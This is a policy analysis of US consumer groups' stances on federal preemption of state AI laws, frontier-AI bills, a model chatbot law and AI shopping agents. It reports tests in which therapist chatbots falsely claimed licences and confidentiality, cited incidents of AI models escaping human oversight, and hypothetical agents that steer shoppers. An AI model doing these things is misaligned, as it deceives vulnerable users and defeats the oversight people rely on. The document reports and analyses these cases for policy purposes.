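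CR also cited its own study of voice cloning, which uses AI to imitate a particular person's speech. CR assessed six products available online free or at low cost and found that most had no meaningful safeguards against fraud or misuse. The study shows that a fraudster could easily find a suitable tool, but not how often fraudsters use one. It also doesn't establish that states should be the ones to regulate these products, since Congress could require the same safeguards, but CR argued that Congress wasn't doing so.

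Its other evidence was the May 2024 survey it later used in Colorado, in which a majority of respondents were uncomfortable with banks, landlords, hospitals and employers using AI for important decisions about them. That discomfort makes a ten-year gap in the rules harder to defend, though it isn't the same as a preference for state over federal rules.

### The AI Action Plan and the defence bill

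Early in July 2025, CR and CFA signed another letter led by Common Sense Media, this time with Encode AI, the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, the Young People's Alliance and Fairplay. The signatories warned congressional leaders against reviving the moratorium in new legislation or in the White House's forthcoming AI Action Plan. Unlike the June letter, this one set out what they wanted from AI regulation, including audits, testing before and after release, whistleblower protection, and explanations and human review for consequential decisions. CR asks for similar measures on its own, except for human review.

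CFA, EPIC and CDT addressed President Trump on 23 July in Demand Progress' *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025), responding to reports that the plan would preempt state laws. The plan came out the same day, and Consumer Reports was worried about a more indirect measure, which would keep federal AI funding from states with "burdensome" AI laws. It objected that nobody could tell which laws counted as burdensome or which funds were at risk, and that uncertainty alone might lead a cautious legislature to drop a bill.

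CR also feared that the plan's push to expedite data centres would weaken protections for clean air and water, and it objected to the plan's review of whether past FTC orders "burden AI innovation". CR had backed one of those orders, a settlement with Rytr, whose software could produce unlimited product reviews from short prompts. The FTC said Rytr knew that some customers were using the software to generate dozens or hundreds of reviews of the same product. Brookman argued that companies should be legally responsible when their design choices make harm more likely.

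In November, supporters of preemption tried to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence policy bill. CFA, EPIC and CDT signed Demand Progress' *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws within the NDAA* (2025) on 19 November. Most of its text came from the earlier letters, but it added a complaint about "sneakily" using an unrelated bill. The Congressional Progressive Caucus (2025), a group of left-wing Democrats in Congress, also formally opposed adding preemption to the bill. So did 36 state attorneys general from both parties, according to the National Association of Attorneys General's *Bipartisan Coalition of 36 State Attorneys General Opposes Federal Ban* (2025). The bill text released on 7 December did not include preemption.

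### The executive order

Four days later Trump signed Executive Order 14365. It directed the attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force whose "sole responsibility" would be to challenge state AI laws, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some of the BEAD money. According to Mitchell's *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations* (2026), it also called for a White House office to recommend federal legislation overriding state laws that conflicted with the administration's policy.

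EPIC's president, Alan Butler, replied that a president has no authority to "eliminate" state laws. He was right that the order repealed no state laws, but it could still lead to lawsuits and lost funding that make AI laws expensive for a state to keep.

EPIC later opposed the White House's legislative framework of March 2026, which called for a "minimally burdensome national standard". It also opposed a policy statement proposed in July, in which the FTC suggested that federal law implicitly overrides a law like Colorado's wherever the two conflict. EPIC answered that the FTC has no power to preempt state law. Like the order, the statement would not repeal any law, but a company could quote it in court.

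### The Great American AI Act

On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act for public comment, without introducing it as a bill. For three years, it would have overridden any state law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". According to Insurance Journal (2026), states could not have required companies to test models before release, but could still have regulated how people use AI.

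Under the draft, development included choosing training objectives, training and fine-tuning a model, and deciding before release whether it met safety thresholds. Generally applicable laws and rules on "post-deployment activities" were exempt. In return, the draft offered federal rules for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. Developers would have had to publish their safety frameworks, report serious incidents and submit to independent audits.

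The Consumer Federation of America (CFA) rejected the draft the next day. In *CFA Statement on the "Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026"* (2026), its director of AI and data privacy, Ben Winters, called the proposed regulatory system "weak and convoluted" and said Congress could pass stronger bipartisan bills that members had already introduced. CFA then joined more than 130 groups in a letter dated 18 June, according to *130+ Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill* (2026) by Demand Progress, which organized the letter. The groups asked Congress to set a national minimum that states may exceed, instead of a limit they may not.

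CR does not appear to have published a position on the draft, and its 2025 statements leave its likely view unclear. CR had said that Congress shouldn't undermine state efforts, which the draft would have done. But it had also objected "especially" to preemption without alternative protections, and the draft contained some, at least for frontier AI. The draft contained much less on the hiring, lending and housing decisions that CR had emphasised.

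| Date | Organiser | Main argument | CR | CFA | EPIC | CDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 May 2025 | Demand Progress | A ten-year moratorium would leave companies unaccountable | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 25 June 2025 | Demand Progress | Tying the moratorium to broadband money makes it worse | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 30 June 2025 | Common Sense Media and three others | The five-year compromise doesn't really protect child safety and artists' laws | Yes | Yes | No | No |
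| Early July 2025 | Common Sense Media and four others | Congress should not revive the moratorium | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| 23 July 2025 | Demand Progress Education Fund | No version of a moratorium is acceptable | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 19 November 2025 | Demand Progress | Preemption doesn't belong in the defence bill | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 18 June 2026 | Demand Progress | A ban on regulating development would reach most AI rules | No | Yes | No | No |

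The signatory lists don't show why CR signed some letters and not others. CR didn't sign the Demand Progress letters of May and June 2025, but its own campaign makes clear that it didn't support the moratorium. EPIC's absence from the June 2026 letter doesn't imply support for preemption either, since EPIC spent much of that year opposing it elsewhere.

### Is every rule on behaviour a rule on development?

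In Demand Progress' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* (2026), the signatories argued that the line between developing AI and deploying it breaks down in practice. If a state forbade chatbots to help anyone build a bioweapon, they said, a company could comply only by training its model not to do so. Training is development, so the company could argue that federal law overrides the state's rule. They concluded that companies could challenge "almost any rule about how an AI must behave" in this way.

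The signatories overstated the technical part. Companies can also refuse dangerous requests and filter answers after training, though the signatories replied that companies treat filters as a thin last line of defence. Their example of an algorithm that denies loans on the basis of race is weaker, because a lender can stop using the algorithm and the draft would leave a general ban on lending discrimination in place. CR's voice-cloning study suggests another counterexample. A state could require companies to check that a speaker has consented before cloning their voice, and a company could add this check to its website without retraining anything.

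The legal part is stronger. Bullock notes that no existing preemption law uses the phrase "specifically regulating", so nobody can be sure how courts would read it. He expects them to consider a state law's effect as well as its wording. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling meat from certain pigs because the ban in effect regulated slaughterhouses, which only federal law could do. By the same logic, a state that banned the sale of models that had failed a safety test would in effect be telling developers how to test them.

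Bullock therefore thinks courts would strike down laws that companies can realistically obey only by changing how they develop models. Laws that merely affect development would be more likely to survive. He thinks courts would almost certainly strike down Texas's ban on developing AI to produce child sexual abuse material, and might strike down state laws on chatbots and children. He also expects them to strike down Colorado's 2026 Act. This is surprising because the Act is largely about notices and human review, but he is presumably thinking of its duties on developers.

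The signatories said industry was already using the argument, and cited criticism of AB 1064, a California bill to protect children from risky AI systems. But the article they cite is from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, and concerns the bill's constitutionality. It shows that opponents of a law can make the argument, though it is not evidence that a court would accept it in a preemption case.

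The signatories thought the greater danger was that even a weak argument can be expensive to defeat. They expected attorneys general with small budgets to drop cases before a court had ruled. That is speculation, but it is quite plausible given how little Colorado has budgeted for its new Act.

### The case for one national standard

In January 2026 a coalition told Congress that temporary preemption would give companies "a single, predictable standard" while legislators worked on a lasting framework. Americans for Prosperity's *AFP Federal AI Preemption Coalition Letter* (2026) also describes growing fragmentation as a threat to national security. Representative Erin Houchin, who supported the June draft, warned that fifty different state laws could make America fall behind China, according to Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American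 AI Act* (2026).

The argument is more convincing for developing models than for using them. A developer can't easily train a separate model for each state, but an employer in Denver can follow Colorado's notice rules with little regard to Texas's. Obernolte and Trahan's draft at least tried to separate development from use in a sensible way.

It is less clear how much the state laws conflict. The Congressional Progressive Caucus counted around 100 AI measures adopted by 38 states in 2025, while Demand Progress and its allies said states had passed very few regulatory bills and had deliberately harmonised them. Both could be true, since a count of measures doesn't show how many conflict. Bullock finds the frontier AI transparency rules in California, New York and Illinois substantially identical.

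Bullock makes a better case for federal regulation, based on the capacity to enforce it. Illinois will require audits of frontier developers, but the law doesn't expressly let the state write detailed rules, and the developers choose and pay the auditors. Auditors who want more business will therefore have a reason to be lenient. The federal draft would have let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation license auditors and set rules on conflicts of interest, with authorised funding of $100 million a year. Similarly, California's law lets xAI comply by having only a bare-bones safety framework, whereas the draft would have let the Commerce Department set a minimum standard.

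He called the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but concluded that it would do more harm than good as written. It would have blocked state laws until about 2029, as AI became more capable and probably more dangerous. It also would not have protected employees who reported a serious danger unless the danger involved a violation of federal law, and it did not make clear what would happen to a developer that let auditors in and then ignored their advice.

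Demand Progress and its allies agreed that parts of the draft were worthwhile, and said Congress could pass them without preemption. That was possible in principle, but Obernolte had long wanted preemption and appears to have accepted the federal rules in exchange for it. Bullock proposed that Congress override state laws only where it replaced them with federal rules. He also thought that critics who rejected the draft outright underestimated the risks of waiting. On 12 June the administration's use of export controls had forced Anthropic to withdraw its Fable 5 model from the public, and Bullock expected more such improvised decisions if Congress did nothing.

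### The FRONTIER Act

The sponsors moved towards that bargain on 23 July, when they introduced the frontier part of the draft as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. In Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), Representative Scott Peters credited researchers, experts and civil society advocates with improving the bill. He named no groups, so it is hard to say how much the June letter contributed.

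The bill would stop states from imposing new obligations on developers in only three areas: risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Representative Lori Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let state attorneys general opt in to enforce the federal rules and seek penalties of up to $1 million a day for each violation. The House referred the bill to two committees the day it was introduced, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). If Congress doesn't pass it before the new House meets in January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

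On 19 November Trahan went further and called for "floor preemption", under which more protective state laws would stand. The signatories of the June letter had asked for this, but Broadband Breakfast raises the question of who would decide which law is more protective. The federal bill would require the largest developers to have an independent assessment at least every six months. If a state required one only once a year but made the developer publish it in full, a court could reasonably find either law more protective.

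## Where have Consumer Reports' positions or alliances differed from its partners'?

CR has seldom contradicted CFA, EPIC or CDT on AI in public. The clearest difference is in their priorities. CR has joined AI safety groups in warning about catastrophic risks from frontier AI, while CFA wants lawmakers to concentrate on the damage AI already does. The groups have mostly acted separately on chatbots. They come closest to disagreeing about AI agents, programs that carry out tasks such as shopping on a person's behalf. CR thinks agents could put buyers in a stronger position, while CFA thinks they will help companies charge people more.

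### Frontier AI and the September 2026 letter

On 16 September 2026, two months after Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, CR and 19 other organisations wrote to Senate leaders, warning that the most advanced AI systems present "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity". This subject was new for CR, whose own AI recommendations are mostly about loans, rentals, insurance and personal data.

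Some of the signatories, including the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the Future of Life Institute and FAR.AI, work mainly on such risks. Others, such as Common Sense Media, Encode AI, Americans for Responsible Innovation and Public Citizen, had worked with CR against the 2025 moratorium. CFA, EPIC and CDT did not sign.

The signatories wanted the government, not AI companies, to set binding safety standards. They also asked for mandatory independent audits and federal rules that leave states free to go further. They called these demands the minimum for any federal framework, and said whistleblower protection and child safety rules for chatbots also deserved attention.

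Senators were already negotiating a bill and considering a duty of care, under which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the draft would also let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws.

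A binding standard is more demanding than a duty of care, which requires only reasonable steps. Under a duty of care, a developer decides which tests to run and what result is good enough, at least until an official or a court disagrees. But the science of testing AI models is young, and a standard officials write this year could measure the wrong thing by next year. The signatories cited a summer of incidents in which AI models escaped human oversight, and accounts from whistleblowers. Such incidents are good evidence that voluntary controls sometimes fail, but much weaker evidence about the chance of an existential catastrophe.

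Three weeks later, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, released an AI safety framework that included a federal role in testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). This was close to part of what the signatories wanted, though she may well have decided on it independently.

Consumer Federation of America (CFA) published its own programme, *Kitchen Table AI Policy*, on 22 September, six days after the letter. It proposes policy built around privacy, personal autonomy, fairness, safety, affordability and "sanity". CFA wrote that it was time to focus on people and "the very real damage AI companies are doing today". There is no evidence that the programme was a reply to the letter, though the timing makes it look like one.

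CFA's other work that year had a similar emphasis. In July, CFA's Ben Winters submitted testimony on deepfakes, chatbots and fraud against older people to a Senate committee (Winters, 2026, *The AI Deception Machine*). On 30 September, CFA published a letter in which a coalition asked Congress to hold companies accountable when their products facilitate scams.

CFA's order of priorities is defensible because legislators can measure fraud losses and later check whether a law reduced them, while nobody can say how much an audit lowers the chance of a catastrophe. The best counterargument is that Congress can tighten a weak fraud law after people lose money but may not get another chance after a catastrophe.

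This difference matters more if Congress has to choose between consumer protection and frontier safety. Independent audits could serve both, since an auditor could test the same model for its usefulness to scammers and to people planning a cyberattack. But a Senate bill that offered strong frontier standards in exchange for overriding state laws on hiring, chatbots and pricing would force a choice. CR and the other signatories have committed themselves to opposing such a bill, because their minimum requirements include letting states set stricter rules than federal law.

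The Consumer Federation of America (2026) had asked for the same floor when it signed the June letter against the Great American AI Act. CR is perhaps more troubled than the federation by the differences between state laws. In *Consumer Welfare in the Age of Generative AI*, its June 2026 white paper on AI in financial services, CR praised the states for filling gaps but called the result a patchwork that consumers and companies can't easily navigate. A federal floor would only partly solve that problem, because states could still set different rules above it.

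The evidence therefore supports the view that CR and CFA had different priorities, but for EPIC and CDT it shows only that they did not sign. It is also unclear where all four groups stood on the main state bills on frontier AI: California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. CR had signed the 2023 letter on present harms with all three partners, so it did not replace one cause with the other.

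### The People-First Chatbot Bill

CFA's main proposal on chatbots is a model law that Winters wrote with Kara Williams of EPIC and Brendan Bouffard of Fairplay. Privacy Daily's *Advocates Target AI Chatbot Privacy Concerns With 'People-First' Model* (2025) reported it on 9 December 2025, but CFA dates its release to January 2026, when the three groups announced more than 70 endorsements.

The June 2026 version, Winters, Williams and Bouffard's *People-First Chatbot Bill* (2026), covers users of every age and any automated system that simulates conversation. It would bar companies from selling chat logs or using them to target advertising. Companies would need adults' consent to train models on their chats, and could not train on minors' chats at all. They could profile a user's emotions only as far as the user's request required. Government agencies would need a wiretap warrant to obtain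 chats.

A company would also have to tell users that they are talking to a chatbot before the chatbot's first output, every hour after that, and whenever they ask. The company could not imply that the output came from a licensed doctor, lawyer or accountant, or that the chat was confidential.

The safety rules cover death, suicide attempts, psychiatric emergencies, emotional dependence and compulsive use. A company would have to assess its chatbot for these risks and publish information about the assessment at least quarterly. If it knew or should have known that a user was under 18, it would have to disable any feature that created an unreasonable risk of these harms. The bill gives adults no equivalent right to a safer design, although its drafters present it as protection for everybody. The bill's effect would also depend heavily on the state attorney general, who would choose the metrics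 and write the detailed rules.

For adults, the main protection is strict liability, which would make a company pay for any injury it caused a user through its chatbot, even if it had taken all reasonable care. This is far tougher than Colorado's 2024 law, which required only reasonable care, and tougher than CR's request for clearer liability rules.

The drafters compare chatbots to a charger that starts a fire or an airbag that fails to deploy, but those products are defective, and the bill doesn't mention a defect. A company could object that it would have to compensate someone who was hurt while following sensible exercise advice. The drafters could answer that a bereaved family has little chance of proving a developer was careless when even the developer doesn't fully understand its model. Limiting liability to defective products, but making the company prove there was no defect, might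 meet both concerns.

Attorneys general, district attorneys and municipalities could enforce the law. Users could also sue over violations of the privacy and transparency rules without proving any further harm. They could claim $5,000 for each privacy violation, such as a sale of their chats, but only $5,000 in total for all transparency violations, such as missed hourly notices, unless their actual losses were higher.

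Legislators in seven states had introduced versions of the People-First Chatbot Act by 10 July 2026, according to Consumer Federation of America's *CFA Celebrates House Introduction of the People-First Chatbot Act* (2026). Representatives Valerie Foushee and Greg Casar introduced a federal version on 9 July. It would let the FTC, state attorneys general and individual users enforce the rules, and would expressly protect state laws and existing lawsuits against chatbot companies, according to Fairplay's *People-First Chatbot Act Introduced in US House* (2026).

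Neither CR nor CDT is listed as an endorser of the June model or the House bill. CR's recommendations overlap with both texts, particularly on data sales and risk assessments. CR may be stricter than the drafters on training data. Under its proposed data minimisation rule, a user's consent might not be enough unless training is one of the additional uses the rule permits.

EPIC backed one Maryland chatbot bill in February 2026 but withheld support from another, H.B. 952, a month later. EPIC (2026) told senators that H.B. 952 was "ineffective at solving these harms" as drafted and would expose the state to litigation.

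Some of CR's allies on frontier AI also support the bill. The Alliance for Secure AI and Issue One endorsed the model and signed the September letter to the Senate. Common Sense Media and the Institute for Family Studies signed the letter and endorsed the House bill. This overlap makes it hard to describe the two efforts as rival camps, and there is no sign that CR opposes the bill.

### The complaint about therapy chatbots

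The rule against implying a professional licence addresses a practice that CFA had asked regulators to investigate a year earlier. In June 2025, CFA and 21 other groups, including EPIC, filed a complaint about chatbots on Character.AI and Meta's AI Studio that posed as therapists. They sent it to the FTC and to every state's attorney general and mental health licensing board. CR and CDT did not sign the complaint.

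Consumer Federation of America's *In re Unlicensed Practice of Medicine and Mental Health Provider Impersonation* (2025) relies partly on the groups' own tests. A Character.AI therapist chatbot with 46 million recorded interactions claimed to hold two counselling licences, then refused to give a licence number, falsely saying that professional ethics forbade it. A Meta chatbot claimed to be licensed in Washington, New York and Maryland, then in 33 more jurisdictions.

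In the most telling test, the groups created a trauma therapist character on Character.AI and described it as unlicensed. The chatbot still told the tester that it was licensed in North Carolina and gave a licence number. Character.AI could hardly blame the character's creator for that. A handful of conversations can't show how often this happens, but a regulator doesn't need to know the frequency to decide whether to investigate.

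The chatbots also promised confidentiality, but both companies' terms let them use chats for purposes such as product development and marketing. Users who believed the promise might disclose things they would otherwise keep private.

CFA asked regulators for investigations, enforcement and guidance. Pennsylvania's medical board filed its own complaint against Character.AI's maker on 1 May 2026, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1108*, but there is no evidence that CFA's complaint prompted it.

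The groups also cited a May 2025 ruling that let a lawsuit against Character.AI over a teenager's death proceed as a product liability case. They treated the ruling as confirmation that chatbots are products. The ruling helps their argument, but the court was only deciding whether the case could continue, and other courts may disagree. That uncertainty is a good reason for the model bill to state that chatbots are products.

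### AI agents that act for consumers

In October 2024, Consumer Reports published Dazza Greenwood's *Empowering Consumers with Personal AI Agents*, which argued for agents that work only for their users. Greenwood proposed that companies offering these agents should owe a "duty of loyalty", which would require them to operate the agent in the user's best interests. The agent could then book travel or make purchases much as a trustworthy human representative would.

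Consumer Reports has since included loyalty among the principles of its *Consumer Finance AI Standard*, along with consumers' control over any AI that acts for them. Its *Building Consumer Agency* suggested that agents could also find patterns across many consumers and organise collective action. A shopper overcharged by $4 will probably let it go, but an agent serving 100,000 such shoppers might notice the pattern and help them demand $400,000 back.

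CR has some stake in this market. It runs Permission Slip, a service that makes privacy requests to companies for its users, and announced a paid upgrade in October 2024. Running the service gives CR practical knowledge of acting as someone's agent, and also a reason to hope that people will accept the idea.

The Consumer Federation of America is much less hopeful about AI agents than Consumer Reports. In its *No Matter How Cute They Look, AI Agents Are Not Your Friends*, published on 13 October 2026, Winters called agents "a dream scenario for surveillance pricing". He argued that they give companies more data, trust and access, with even less responsibility.

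Suppose a woman's fridge breaks and she asks a shop's AI agent for a replacement by tomorrow. Her request shows that she is in a hurry, and if she has connected the agent to her email or bank account, that data may show what she can afford. The shop could use this information to raise the price or hide the cheaper models. A search engine would have collected less information about her, and she might have trusted it less.

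Walmart's experience suggests that shopping assistants can be lucrative for retailers. Its chief executive told investors that shoppers who used its assistant, Sparky, spent about 35% more than those who did not, according to The Capitol Forum's *An Old Fix for a New Kind of Salesman*. But people planning a large purchase may be more likely to open Sparky, so the assistant may not have caused the difference. The figure also doesn't show that anyone paid a higher price for the same item. Britain's competition regulator has warned more generally that agents could steer users towards outcomes that benefit the companies that built them, Futurism reported.

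CR's best answer to CFA is that Sparky acts on Walmart's behalf. An agent that owed the woman loyalty would not reveal that her fridge was broken, and it would compare several shops. It might also hide how much she would pay. *Privacy and prices* (2026), a blog post, suggested training an agent to impersonate a customer who is unwilling to pay much. If shops will use AI to set prices anyway, she may be worse off without an AI of her own.

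That answer depends on the agent being loyal to the shopper, which she can't easily check. An agent that takes a commission from one retailer may recommend a reasonable fridge but leave out a better offer, which she will never see. CR recognises this and says builders must prove their systems are loyal. A legal duty would help, but someone would still need to test the agents and penalise the builders of disloyal ones. Lindsay Owens of the Groundwork Collaborative, a progressive economic policy group, thinks agents could be immensely useful. But in *How Do We Stop AI Agents*, Owens argued that fiduciary duties, which oblige an adviser to put the client first, would probably not be enough without privacy and antitrust enforcement.

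Greenwood wanted every action to be traceable to the agent's user, so that someone is legally responsible for it. But a shop that can identify the user can also look up her history and use it to set the price of the fridge. The agent might withhold her identity until the shop has committed to a price, though shops could refuse to deal with anonymous agents.

CFA's own model bill would not fully solve the problem either. It would restrict a shop's chatbot from using a shopper's purchase history, but it doesn't expressly forbid the shop from setting a price based on what she types into the chat. Forbidding that would take a separate law on surveillance pricing, which CR also supports.

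CR and CFA are therefore partly talking about different products. CFA's warning applies to the agents that companies have an incentive to sell now, while CR is describing agents that would have to meet a standard few companies have accepted. But they do differ in how much they expect from the technology. CR has suggested that agents could be especially valuable "if we can't rely on regulators", but that is unlikely if regulators must also enforce the agents' loyalty. In response to an FTC proposal on personalised prices, CR argued that shoppers shouldn't have to read detailed disclosures to avoid a higher price, and by the same reasoning they shouldn't have to find a trustworthy agent to avoid one.
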